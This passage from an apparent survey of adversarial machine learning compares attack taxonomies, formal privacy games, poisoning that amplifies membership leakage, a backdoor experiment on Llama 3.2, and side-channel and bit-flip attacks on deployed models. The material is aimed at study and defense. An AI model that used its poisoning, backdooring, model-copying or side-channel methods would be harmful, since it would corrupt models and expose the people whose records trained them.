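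Biggio and Roli also objected to the common belief that the field began in 2014, after the discovery that tiny changes fool deep networks. Two research groups had shown around 2004 that a few changes to an email could fool a linear spam filter without making the message hard to read. In their view, deep learning researchers had been rediscovering phenomena that others had studied.

### The system around the model

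Papernot and colleagues posted their survey in 2016 and published a revised version in 2018 as *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*. They began with the path that data takes through a system. In a hospital, a scanner produces an image, software resizes it, the model calculates probabilities, and a doctor or another program acts on them. An attacker may interfere at any stage. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign needs it to still work after the camera has captured it and software has processed the image, while one who can submit an image file directly controls every pixel in it.

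Papernot and colleagues rank attackers who interfere with training by what they can do. The weakest can only read some of the training data, which may be enough to build a substitute model and test attacks on it. Stronger attackers can insert or alter records, and the strongest can change the learning algorithm. The dishonest trainer in the BadNets experiments ranks near the top because it could change the settings as well as the images, while someone who edits a web page ranks much lower.

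The general surveys add privacy to the traditional goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Whether an attack threatens confidentiality or privacy depends partly on who distrusts whom. A company that sells access to its model may want to keep the parameters from its customers, while patients may want to keep their records from the company or its other customers. The surveys also point out that availability means little for a model by itself. If an attack makes a driverless car's vision system report an obstacle that isn't there, the model still produces output promptly, but the owner can't use the car.

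The survey's main table classifies attacks made at inference time. Its columns list the attacker's goals: causing any wrong answer, causing a chosen wrong answer, learning whether a record was in the training data, extracting training data, or extracting the model itself. Its rows show whether the attack is white-box or black-box, whether the attacker can reach the model directly or only through the rest of the system, and whether the attacker has training data. The 2018 version lists 15 works on causing wrong answers and six on extracting information. It lists no privacy attacks that work only through the surrounding system, such as by showing objects to a camera. The table helps researchers find untested combinations, but it doesn't record how often any attack succeeded.

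### The "no free lunch" theorems

The 2016 version ends with two theorems about a tension between resisting attacks and making accurate predictions. They concern a whole class of models, such as every classifier that separates two groups with a straight line. Let *L* be the lowest average loss that any model in the class can reach on ordinary data. Papernot and colleagues call an attack effective if the attacker can choose inputs on which even the best model for those inputs has a loss of *L* + α. If an attacker is present with probability *q*, then for every model in the class

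expected loss ≥ (1 − *q*) × *L* + *q* × (*L* + α) = *L* + *q* × α

Suppose the best possible loss on ordinary data is 0.05, an attack raises it by 0.20, and an attacker is present 10% of the time. No model in the class can then have an expected loss below 0.07. Choosing randomly among several models doesn't help, because the same limit applies to each.

Under the second theorem, if a richer class of models lowers the achievable loss by β on every kind of data, some model in that class can also lower the figure above by β, provided the attacker designed the attack for the simpler class. An attack that works against the richer class removes this advantage. Richer models also need more data to avoid overfitting, so a developer with a fixed dataset has to compromise.

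The definition of an effective attack already contains most of the first result. Papernot and colleagues assume that such attacks exist, leaving open when they do, and that the learner has enough data to find the best model in its class. The theorem applies only if every model in the class would do badly on the attacker's inputs. Fooling the deployed model isn't sufficient, because the developer might fix that by training on those inputs. People still recognize most adversarial images, so a good enough class of models might contain one that recognizes them too, and then α could be zero.

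The theorems therefore don't prove that accuracy and robustness conflict. Papernot and colleagues themselves call the choice between the two a false one, since nobody can manipulate a classifier that is right about every possible input. Experiments provide better evidence of a practical conflict, such as the lower accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models on unaltered images. The 2018 version omits the theorems and calls for a better theory of how sensitive models are to their training data and inputs.

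### Sorting attacks by what they steal

Rigaki and Garcia (2020), in *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning*, cover only attacks that extract information. They analyzed more than 40 papers from 2014 to 2020, found by searching for attack names and then following citations to and from the results. They classify attacks by what the attacker knows and what is at risk: the training data, or the model's parameters, architecture and training settings.

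General surveys list property inference alongside membership inference, reconstruction and model extraction. In property inference, the attacker learns something about the training set as a whole. For example, a competitor might want to know whether most of the patients in a hospital's training data were smokers. Ateniese and other researchers showed how to do this with access to a model's parameters. The attacker trains many models, some on datasets with the property and some on datasets without it, then trains another classifier to distinguish the two groups. The method resembles the shadow-model attack, but the result needn't expose any one patient.

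Rigaki and Garcia attribute leakage to several causes, including how developers build a model, poor generalization, and the memorization of sensitive examples. Training a model to resist adversarial examples can also affect how much it leaks. Later experiments by Carlini and colleagues support the view that leakage has causes besides overfitting.

Copying a model violates its owner's confidentiality but does not expose anyone's personal data. Rigaki and Garcia include it partly because other surveys do and partly because an attacker can use the copy to prepare further attacks. They also cite an argument by Veale and other researchers that if membership inference can identify people, the model itself might count as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). European regulators later considered that question.

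### Lists for developers and regulators

NIST wrote its taxonomy to give people who build and assess AI systems a shared vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues intend it to inform later standards and practice guides. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and pairs them with methods for reducing the risk. The guidelines are voluntary, as Finadium's *NIST finalizes guidelines for adversarial attacks on AI systems* notes.

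The 2025 edition treats systems that make predictions separately from those that generate content. For both, Vassilev and colleagues list three possible goals for an attacker: compromising availability, integrity or privacy. For generative systems they add misuse, in which someone gets around a model's restrictions to obtain, for example, instructions for a crime. The older surveys had no such category because they dealt with predictive systems such as spam filters, which can't produce such instructions.

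Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires protection against some of these attacks in high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and medicine. Developers must make these systems resistant to outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, the systems must have measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples, "confidentiality attacks" and "model flaws". The Act doesn't define how much resistance is enough. The requirement was originally due to take effect on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, respectively.

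The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed when a model counts as anonymous under the GDPR in Opinion 28/2024. A model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining that data through queries, is insignificant, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Containing parameters instead of records isn't enough. Regulators can consider evidence such as tests of the model's resistance to membership and attribute inference, model inversion, reconstruction and the reproduction of training text.

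The opinion sets no numerical limit, so a developer has to decide what to measure. Aerni and colleagues recommend testing the result for the most exposed person, which seems more relevant than an average because the GDPR protects individuals.

Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), written with researchers at Harvard, is meant for engineers and lawyers as well as security specialists. It lists 11 deliberate attacks and six kinds of accident, such as a system finding an unintended way to maximize its reward. The attacks include a system-level one, exploiting bugs in the software a model depends on. This breadth makes the list useful for planning an incident response before anyone knows whether the failure was deliberate, but less useful for comparing methods of attack.

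### The eight attacks in three schemes

The table applies three of the schemes to the attacks in the earlier sections and splits data poisoning by aim. Several attacks are newer than the schemes, so the table gives the closest matches.

| Attack | Barreno and colleagues, 2010 | Papernot and colleagues, 2018 | Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Exploratory, but no category for the harm | Privacy: membership | Privacy: membership inference |
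| Training data extraction | Exploratory, but no category for the harm | Privacy: training data extraction | Privacy: extraction of training data |
| Model inversion | Exploratory, but no category for the harm | Privacy: training data extraction | Privacy: data reconstruction |
| Model extraction | Exploratory integrity, if a step toward evasion | Confidentiality: model extraction | Privacy: model extraction |
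| Distillation | None | Closest to model extraction | Closest to model extraction |
| Poisoning to lower overall accuracy | Causative availability, indiscriminate | Availability, during training | Availability: poisoning |
| Poisoning aimed at chosen inputs | Causative integrity, targeted | Integrity, during training | Integrity: targeted poisoning |
| Backdoor | Causative integrity | Integrity, during training | Integrity: backdoor poisoning |
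| Adversarial example | Exploratory integrity | Integrity: wrong answer, any or chosen | Integrity: evasion |

The schemes are most consistent on poisoning and adversarial examples, the attacks closest to the spam problems that the Berkeley group started with, and less consistent on model extraction. Barreno and colleagues discuss a method for reverse-engineering a classifier, but classify it as an integrity attack because its purpose was to find a message that would get past the filter. Their scheme has no category for a competitor who wants to sell a copy of the model. NIST's taxonomy classifies model extraction as a privacy attack, although the victim may be a company.

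### One name, several meanings

The term "targeted" causes the most confusion. The Berkeley group uses it to describe which inputs the attacker cares about, while Carlini and Wagner use it for attacks that aim at a particular wrong label. The yellow-square backdoor works on any stop sign with the square on it, so it is fairly indiscriminate in the Berkeley sense, but it is targeted in Carlini and Wagner's sense because it is always meant to produce the label "speed limit". Biggio and Roli avoid the problem by giving each meaning its own category, and Papernot and colleagues use "source-target misclassification" for Carlini and Wagner's meaning.

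The meaning of "white-box" varies almost as much. Papernot and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its parameters, because the attacker has some information about the model. Biggio and Roli call this gray-box, as does the NIST taxonomy, and Rigaki and Garcia call it partial white-box. A developer who reads that a defense withstood white-box attacks has to check how much the attackers in the tests knew about the model.

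"Availability" changed meaning even within the Berkeley group. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues used it for attacks that cause so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes useless. By 2010 it usually meant blocking legitimate input. Huang and colleagues give both definitions in the same section. Under the 2010 definition, an attack that makes a hospital's classifier diagnose pneumonia in healthy patients would affect availability, because it causes false positives. Papernot and colleagues would call it an attack on integrity if the attacker had chosen that diagnosis.

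The term "training data extraction" can also be misleading. In their table, Papernot and colleagues apply it to the warfarin attack, face reconstruction and property inference, none of which necessarily recovers an actual training record. They acknowledge this in the text for the reconstructed faces. The later attack on GPT-2 did recover real training text.

### What fits badly

Distillation fits poorly into these schemes because they classify what an attacker does to a model by knowledge, access or timing, while the objection to distillation is mostly that the developer did not agree to it.

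Reconstructing records from shared gradients is hard to classify for a different reason. It happens during training but need not alter the training, so it is neither causative nor an attack on a finished model. Rigaki and Garcia handle this better by recording separately when an attack takes place, and they note that most attacks on models trained jointly by several parties happen during training. Papernot and colleagues exclude the theft of data during training from their survey because they consider it an ordinary access control problem, a boundary discussed in a later section.

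Attacks that combine several steps are also hard to classify. Evasion through a substitute model is an integrity attack when classified by its goal, but a defender could stop it while the attacker is still copying the model. A list of separate attacks doesn't show such connections between attacks. The next section covers Salem and colleagues' formal survey of privacy attacks, which deals with some of them.

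### How much the surveys could establish

Nearly all the evidence behind these schemes came from classifiers. Barreno and colleagues limited their analysis to classification with two classes and left other cases for future work. Biggio and Roli's framework covers only models trained on labeled examples. Papernot and colleagues found that research on poisoning was almost all about classifiers, but they expected the methods to carry over to other systems because many of them contain similar components. Rigaki and Garcia also found mostly attacks on models trained on labeled examples, and knew of no privacy attack on reinforcement learning.

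Some ideas carried over to language models, which can have backdoors and can be tested for whether they trained on a particular text. But the measured results often differed. The likelihood ratio attack was far less precise against language models than against small image classifiers, and a category that contains both cases doesn't show that difference.

The general surveys also mostly accepted published success rates. The Berkeley group tested its own attacks on spam filters, and Papernot and colleagues reported that other researchers had broken some defenses, including defensive distillation. But none of these surveys reran a large set of attacks under the same conditions. That would have been difficult across so many kinds of model and data, and it wasn't their main purpose. The surveys of membership inference that did run their own tests found serious problems, such as attacks that failed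 against well-trained classifiers and test sets in which members and non-members could be told apart by date.

A developer can use the general surveys as a checklist of attacks to test. To decide which ones deserve the most effort, the developer needs results from attacks on a similar model, trained on similar data, by an attacker with realistic access.

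## How the attacks strengthen and depend on one another

The original papers often define the same attack in slightly different ways, which makes it hard to work out whether a model that resists one attack also resists the others. In *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) rewrote the attacks on training data as games, a method cryptographers use to define and compare kinds of security.

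### Attacks as games

In each game, a challenger trains a model and keeps something secret, and an adversary tries to guess the secret. The membership game has six steps:

1. The challenger draws a training set of *n* records from a population.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin.
3. On heads, the challenger picks a record at random from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a new one from the population.
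4. The challenger trains a model on the training set.
5. The adversary receives the model and the chosen record, and also knows the training algorithm, the value of *n* and how common each kind of record is in the population.
6. The adversary guesses how the coin landed.

The score is the advantage that Yeom and colleagues used, which for a fair coin works out as

advantage = 2 × probability of a correct guess − 1

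An adversary who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2.

Small changes to the game's rules can greatly change its results. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have identical, unremarkable records. Some versions of the game draw non-members only from records that don't occur in the training set. The unremarkable record is almost certain to be in the training set, so it almost never appears as a non-member. An adversary who answers "member" for that record and "non-member" for all others has an advantage of about 0.5 without looking at the model. Who picks the record also matters. Picking it at random measures the risk to a typical patient, while letting the adversary pick it measures the risk to the most exposed one.

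In the attribute inference game, the adversary sees part of a record and must infer a missing detail. The adversary's advantage is its success rate on training records minus its success rate on new ones. An attack that relies on a medical fact that applies to everyone, as the warfarin attack mostly did, therefore scores close to zero. In the reconstruction game, the adversary receives the model and all but one of the training records, and must reconstruct the missing record.

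In the property inference game, suppose 20% of patients in one region smoke and 60% in another. The challenger flips a coin to choose a region and trains a model only on records from that region. The adversary then has to tell from the model which region was chosen. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a group is underrepresented in the training data.

### Turning one attack into another

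A reduction is a recipe for turning any successful attack in one game into a successful attack in another, with

advantage in the new game ≥ *c* × advantage in the old game

for some constant *c* above zero. It also helps defenders, because a model that resists every attack in the new game must then resist every attack in the old one. If *c* is tiny, though, the guarantee is worth little.

An adversary can use a good reconstruction attack to infer membership. Suppose the adversary knows every training record but one, and knows that the remaining patient is either 40 or 70. The reconstruction attack estimates the age as 47, so the adversary picks the closer candidate, the 40-year-old. This works whenever the estimate is off by less than 15 years, half the distance between the candidates. If the attack is that accurate 80% of the time, the membership advantage is at least 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

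The reverse is much harder, because a membership attack can only check a record that someone already has. The adversary could guess a record at random and output it if the membership attack classifies it as a member, but then *c* is one divided by the number of possible records. With 30 yes-or-no answers per record, there are over a billion possible records, so even a perfect membership attack would give almost no advantage.

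Testing every possible record instead produces too many false positives. Suppose 1,000 of 100 million candidate records are training records. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would add about 100,000 wrong records to at most 1,000 right ones. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) proves that exhaustive testing works if the false-positive rate is low enough, about one in 10 billion in this example. The proof also lets the adversary design the population the data comes from, which a real attacker can't do.

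A model can resist membership inference and still allow reconstruction. Suppose the model is just a count of how many of 10,000 patients have high blood pressure, and half the population has it. Someone who doesn't know the other patients learns almost nothing from the count about whether a particular person is included, and Salem and colleagues prove that the advantage is at most 1/√10,000, or 0.01. But the adversary in the reconstruction game knows the other 9,999 results and can subtract them from the count to get the remaining patient's result. The outcomes differ only because the two adversaries know different things. If the membership adversary also knows all the other records, as in the example with the ages, resisting membership inference does rule out accurate reconstruction.

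The survey also includes a game based on differential privacy, in which the adversary chooses the whole dataset and two candidates for the last record, then guesses which candidate the challenger used. For every pair of games, it gives either a reduction or a counterexample:

| A model that resists | Also resists membership inference | Attribute inference | Reconstruction | The differential privacy game | Property inference |
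|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | – | Yes | No | No | No |
| Attribute inference | Weakly | – | No | No | No |
| Reconstruction | Weakly | Weakly | – | No | No |
| The differential privacy game | Yes | Yes | Under some conditions | – | No |
| Property inference | No | No | No | No | – |

"Weakly" means the guarantee shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. "No" means there is at least one counterexample, so resisting one attack may still help against the other in practice.

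Property inference has no connection to the other games because it concerns proportions rather than individuals. In a training set of 10,000 patients, about 2,000 or 6,000 will be smokers, depending on the region. Randomly adding a few dozen to that count, or subtracting them, can hide any one patient but not the region. Ateniese and colleagues showed this with a differentially private classifier of network traffic, which still revealed that its training data included traffic from Google's website.

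Some membership tests accidentally measure property inference as well. Suppose a model was trained on one hospital's records and all the non-members in the test come from another hospital. An attack can succeed just by working out which hospital supplied the data. Salem and colleagues prove that such an attack's advantage is at most the sum of the best membership advantage and the best property inference advantage. Banaei and colleagues' comparison of scientific papers with Stack Exchange posts failed in a similar way.

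Differential privacy does limit the attacks on individuals, and Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, found that one formula covers several of them. In terms of ε and δ, it implies

attack's success rate ≤ e^ε × success rate without the model + δ

This is the limit on membership inference, with the chance of guessing correctly without the model in place of the false-positive rate. For a random four-digit secret, with ε = 1 and negligible δ, an attacker's single guess is right at most 0.027% of the time, compared with 0.01% without the model.

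Kulynych's team gets tighter limits by using the full trade-off between true and false positives instead of just ε and δ. For state-level data from the 2020 US census, with an ε of 10.6, the analysis in Salem's survey limits attribute inference to more than 99 percentage points better than guessing. The newer method lowers that limit to 52 points.

### Poisoning a model to expose other people's records

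An attacker who can add training data may be able to make a model leak more about other people's data. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) did this by planting a few records before training and querying the model afterward.

The attacker plants copies of the target's record with a wrong label. If the genuine record is in the training set, its label contradicts theirs, and it has an unusually large effect on the model. Correctly labeled copies would be counterproductive, because the model would memorize the record whether or not the original was there.

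A simple example is a classifier that takes a vote among the three training records most similar to a new patient's. Suppose the target has pneumonia. The attacker plants two exact copies of the target's record, one labeled "pneumonia" and the other "bronchitis", and a very slightly altered copy also labeled "bronchitis". The attacker then queries the classifier with the target's record. If the genuine record is in the training set, it and the two exact copies are the closest matches, and they vote 2–1 for pneumonia. Otherwise, the three planted records vote 2–1 for bronchitis. This single query reveals whether the genuine record is in the training set, as long as no other patient's record is as similar to it as the altered copy.

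The effect on neural networks is less clear-cut but still large:

| Attack | Planted for each target | Measure | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference, CIFAR-10 | 8 images | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | 7% | 59% |
| Inferring gender, census data | 16 records | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | 1% | 30% |
| Extracting a six-digit number, small language model | 64 passages | Median number of guesses | 9,018 | 230 |

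Poisoning the training data can make it easier to tell whether a model trained on a particular example. For one photograph of a ship, unpoisoned models gave the correct label a confidence of 99.99–100% if they had trained on the photograph and 99.98–100% if they hadn't. Adding 16 mislabeled copies to the training data lowered those ranges to 0.4–28.5% and 0–2.4%, so any confidence above 2.4% showed that the model had trained on the correctly labeled original.

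Poisoning was most effective against the records that seemed safest. For the 5% of images that were hardest to detect, planting four copies of each image raised the true-positive rate from 0.1% to 43%. If strangers can contribute data, people with ordinary records therefore can't assume that only outliers are at risk.

The attacker has to know the target record, at least approximately, before training begins. The planted copies are also easy to recognize as mislabeled, and the researchers didn't try to hide them from a filter. To save computation, they attacked 250 images at once, which lowered the models' accuracy from 92% to as little as 88%, but attacking only 50 gave similar results. In the language-model experiment, the attacker also chose the text just before the secret number. When that text was fixed, poisoning helped much less, cutting the number of guesses by a factor of about 3.5.

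A dishonest partner can make it easier to identify whose records were used to train a model, which can harm many people at once. Cryptographic protocols let two hospitals train a model together without showing each other their records, but each hospital still decides what to contribute. In a simulation with images, one party supplied half the data and gave all of it the same label. When the attack was set to find half of the other party's training images, this mislabelling cut the share of images wrongly identified as training data from 24% to 3% of those not used in training.

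Differential privacy would limit these attacks, because its guarantee also covers a record that poisoning has turned into an outlier. Tramèr and colleagues tested a simpler substitute, which caps each example's loss during training. A moderate cap made planting several copies counterproductive, but ordinary membership inference still worked well. The cap had no effect on the dishonest partner's attack.

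Model extraction can also help an attacker carry out other attacks. The attack on MetaMind's digit classifier needed only a rough copy of the model to design adversarial examples. In the privacy games, stealing a model amounts to moving from black-box to white-box access. White-box access requires the target's actual parameters, however, and a substitute trained on the target's answers may not contain the same traces of the training data.

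### When a defense helps a different attack

Adversarial training makes a model resist small changes to its training images much better than changes to new ones. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, turned this difference into a membership attack. The attacker alters an image and checks whether the model is still confident in the correct label. They compared this with an attack that uses the confidence on the original image, and the last column gives the better result for each CIFAR-10 model:

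| Training method | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy on altered training images | Accuracy on altered new images | Accuracy of the membership attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 87.3% | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |
| Distributional adversarial | 90.1% | 40.6% | 25.9% | 67.2% |
| Difference-based adversarial | 88.0% | 76.1% | 46.5% | 67.1% |

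PGD training raised the attack's advantage from about 0.15 to 0.51. Difference-based training gave almost the same protection on new images but leaked less, so the privacy lost for a given level of robustness depends on the training method. Song and colleagues measured only accuracy, using a pool that was half members and thresholds chosen to give the best result, so their figures don't show how many people an outsider could confidently identify.

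Adversarial training can also make a model easier to copy. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) trained copies of image classifiers on the classifiers' outputs for public images. Copies of adversarially trained models reached up to 1.2 times the accuracy and agreement with the original model that copies of ordinary models did, with less than three-quarters of the queries. These copies also inherited some resistance to adversarial examples, so a competitor would get part of the benefit of the expensive training.

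### How general these effects are

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, conjecture that defenses have such side effects on unrelated attacks because they change how much a model overfits or memorizes. They list the factors related to each defense and attack, such as the model's size, the number of rare records and how differently the model treats training and new data. Adversarial training increases this last difference, which helps membership inference, while differential privacy reduces the difference.

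Duddu and colleagues used this approach to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and their experiments confirmed both. But the factors can have opposite effects. Adversarial training also moves most training records farther from the boundary between classes, which they associate with less membership leakage. Developers still need experiments to find out which effect will be larger, because they can't determine this from the list alone.

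Newer tests give mixed results. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for measuring these interactions. In its tests, adversarial training had no consistent effect on attribute inference. Stronger adversarial training often made copies agree more closely with the target, but sometimes the target had become a poor model. On CIFAR-10, the target with the strongest adversarial training was only about 62% accurate on ordinary images and 19% accurate under attack. The paper therefore leaves open whether robust models are inherently easier to copy.

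They also tested whether differential privacy stops a backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2, in its 3-billion-parameter version, on 67,349 examples to classify the sentiment of text, with a trigger word in some of them. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label:

| Poisoned examples | No defense | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
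| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 at ε = 1. The formal guarantee can't explain the protection against 67 examples, because even at ε = 1 it would allow the backdoor's probability to grow by a factor of e⁶⁷. The noise and the limit on each example's influence apparently give more protection in practice than the proof guarantees. But Waheed and colleagues cite earlier work in which private models were more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary ones. Their own results also show that this defense could look excellent or useless if tested at only one poisoning rate, depending on the rate.

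## Where algorithmic attacks end and system-level attacks begin

A dishonest administrator could copy a hospital's model without querying it, and another customer of the same cloud provider might learn about the model by timing the memory it shares with the hospital. Banerjee and colleagues call these system attacks. They argued in 2024 that systematizations of knowledge had covered algorithmic attacks well, citing Papernot and colleagues' general survey, Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos on membership inference, and Dibbo on model inversion. They knew of no similar work on flaws in the software and hardware that AI systems run on. Oliynyk and colleagues had included power and timing measurements in their 2023 survey, but only as ways to steal a model.

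Papernot and colleagues deliberately left the theft of data or models during training to others, calling it "a traditional access control problem". They reasoned that a thief's success depends on access to the computer holding the data, whether or not the data will be used to train a model. This reasoning applies less well to federated learning than to a stolen disk of patient records, because reconstructing records from gradients depends on how the model learns.

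Banerjee and colleagues were most concerned with "compound" AI systems, which combine several models with databases, filters and other tools. Each part depends on a large amount of ordinary software. They list about 40 published vulnerabilities in it, including one in LangChain, a toolkit for building such systems, that let attackers insert their own database commands. They then rank attackers by four levels of access:

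| Access | Who might have it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Remote software | Anyone with an account | Sending queries or competing for the system's resources |
| Privileged software | A dishonest cloud administrator | Monitoring or disrupting the system through its operating system |
| Digital hardware | Another customer on the same server | Timing shared memory or reading the processor's activity counters |
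| Physical hardware | Someone holding a device that runs the model | Measuring power, reading memory chips or causing faults |

The ranking is based on access to the machine, so it fits algorithmic attacks poorly. An attacker who downloads a model's published parameters has white-box knowledge without any access to the victim's computer, and one who poisons training data may only need to edit a web page.

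Banerjee and colleagues also sort attack techniques by stage, using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of how real attackers behave. The stages run from finding a target and getting in, through preparing and carrying out the attack, to collecting information and causing harm. They classify data poisoning as a way in, while most earlier surveys treat it as a complete attack. Unlike a list of separate attacks, this arrangement shows how one attack can supply what another needs. But they only outline their new attack chains for compound systems, without testing them, and leave scoring the severity of attacks to future work.

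### Two ways to copy a model

The query attacks described earlier calculate a model's parameters from its answers. A side-channel attack measures how the computation runs.

Suppose the hospital's model and an attacker's program share a server and use the same library of mathematical routines. The processor keeps recently used code in a small, fast memory called a cache. The attacker clears a routine from the cache, waits briefly, and times how long it takes to reload. If it reloads quickly, the hospital's model has probably just used it. The order and number of these uses give clues to the model's layers and their sizes. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes several cache attacks that recovered the structure of image classifiers.

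Recovering the weights usually takes finer measurements. Many chips use slightly more power when they handle a number with more 1s in binary. Suppose a weight is either 3 or 5, and the attacker sends the input 5 and then the input 3:

| Weight | Product with input 5 | Product with input 3 | Expected change in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15, or 1111 | 9, or 1001 | Falls |
| 5 | 25, or 11001 | 15, or 1111 | Rises |

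Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker compares such predictions with many measurements. Mohammadi and colleagues report that one team recovered weights from a graphics chip's electromagnetic emissions, and that others reconstructed users' input images from power measurements. These attacks are harder than recovering a cryptographic key because a network can have billions of parameters, whereas a key is short and has a fixed length.

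A side channel can also make a query attack easier. Some query attacks require the attacker to know the network's architecture, which a cache attack might reveal. Banerjee and colleagues describe a similar combination, in which the attacker learns the architecture from the hardware and then trains a copy on the model's answers.

The defenses against algorithmic and system-level attacks have little in common. Rounding a model's answers doesn't stop someone who takes measurements from the chip. Encrypting memory stops an attacker from reading the parameters directly, but Mohammadi and colleagues cite an attack that recovered an encrypted model's structure and parameters from the pattern of its memory accesses. Hardware designers can make operations take the same time regardless of the data, disguise power use, or disable activity counters, though some of these measures slow the system down.

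### Two ways to corrupt a model

An attacker can also change a model's parameters after training. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses one row of cells so often that it disturbs the charge in neighboring rows, turning some 0s into 1s or the reverse. If those rows hold a model's parameters, the attack changes the model without altering its training data.

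The effect depends on which bit flips. For a weight of 0.5 stored in the standard 32-bit format, flipping the last bit changes the value by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which could ruin every answer that depends on it. Banerjee and colleagues note that many large models tolerate random flips, especially in early layers. Attackers therefore first search for the most damaging bits, an algorithmic problem that requires knowledge of the parameters, and then use the hardware fault to flip them.

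| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker achieves | What can help stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying by queries | An account, preferably with exact scores | A full copy of a small network, or one layer or an imitation of a large one | Less detailed answers, limits on queries |
| Copying by side channels | A program on the same machine, or physical access | Usually the architecture, sometimes weights or users' inputs | Separating customers, hiding timing and power differences |
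| Data poisoning | Influence over some training data | Errors or a backdoor in the trained model | Data filtering, robust training |
| Flipping bits | A way to disturb memory, and knowledge of which bits matter | Errors that last until someone reloads the model | Memory protection, integrity checks |

An integrity check compares the parameters in memory with the ones the developer stored. It can detect a flipped bit but not a backdoor from poisoned data, because the stored parameters already contain the backdoor. Filtering the training data does not protect a model from Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory.

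### Attacks that cross the line

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that meet only half of Banerjee and colleagues' definition of an algorithmic attack: they use only a model's inputs and outputs, but they depend on how the model is deployed. The attacker sends ordinary queries, sometimes after planting training data, and the leak comes from components that developers add around the model.

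One such component is deduplication, which developers use partly to protect privacy. Suppose a filter deletes every copy of any image that occurs more than once. An attacker plants a mislabeled copy of a target image and later tests whether the model trained on the planted copy. If it didn't, the filter must have found the original and deleted both. On CIFAR-10, this attack found 98% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, compared with 2.7% for the likelihood ratio attack. When the filter kept one copy of each image, a single planted copy found 41%. Against a filter that also removed near-copies but kept one, eight carefully designed near-copies found 90%. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because they consider leaving duplicates in the data much riskier.

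Deduplication can also undermine differential privacy. The researchers planted 256 near-copies of one image, so that removing that image from the original data changed 256 records in the filtered data. Training with a nominal ε of 1 then gave an actual ε of at least 7.5, and a nominal ε of 3 gave at least 22. The privacy analysis was correct, but it covered only the filtered data.

Filters on a model's output leak information about its training data in a different way. Some services block any text that matches the training data, so if the model writes a passage, that passage wasn't in the data. To test whether a passage was in the data, an attacker can repeat it several times in the prompt and ask the model to continue it. Almost any language model can do this, so a failure suggests that the filter blocked the passage because it matched the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues used the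 filter on GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, to estimate that its training data ended in October 2021.

They also simulated a filter that protected 1,000 private cryptographic keys, and recovered about 90% of them with an average of roughly 340,000 queries. The model had never trained on the keys, so the filter was the only source of the leak.

A filter meant to catch attackers can reveal other customers' queries. One published defense against adversarial examples stores every user's queries and rejects any new image that closely resembles an earlier one. Researchers submitted 2,000 images to it and correctly identified the 1,000 that other users had already sent. A service that pools queries to detect model extraction could have the same problem.

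Banerjee and colleagues call this work "purely algorithmic", which is reasonable because the filters contain no bugs. But retraining the model wouldn't fix the leaks, so the developer has to change the surrounding system. They also say the work showed that a language model trained with differential privacy leaked its data, but the differential privacy experiment used image classifiers.

Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, present the reverse case, in which an attacker exploits an algorithmic weakness through hardware. The attacker has physical access to a small device but never sees the model's answers. The attacker trains shadow models, runs them on an identical device, and measures how power use differs between records that were in their training data and records that were not. The attacker then submits a record to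 the target device and measures the device's power use to infer whether the target model was trained on that record. The attacker must know the model's architecture and the record's correct label, and must have similar data to train the shadow models.

The attack reached an AUC of up to 0.907. In 11 of 16 combinations of model, dataset and device, it beat a membership attack that uses only the model's predicted label. It worked best on models that were also vulnerable to the shadow-model attack, so reducing overfitting should help against both. Hiding the model's outputs helps only against the shadow-model attack. The tests covered only small networks on two simple processors.

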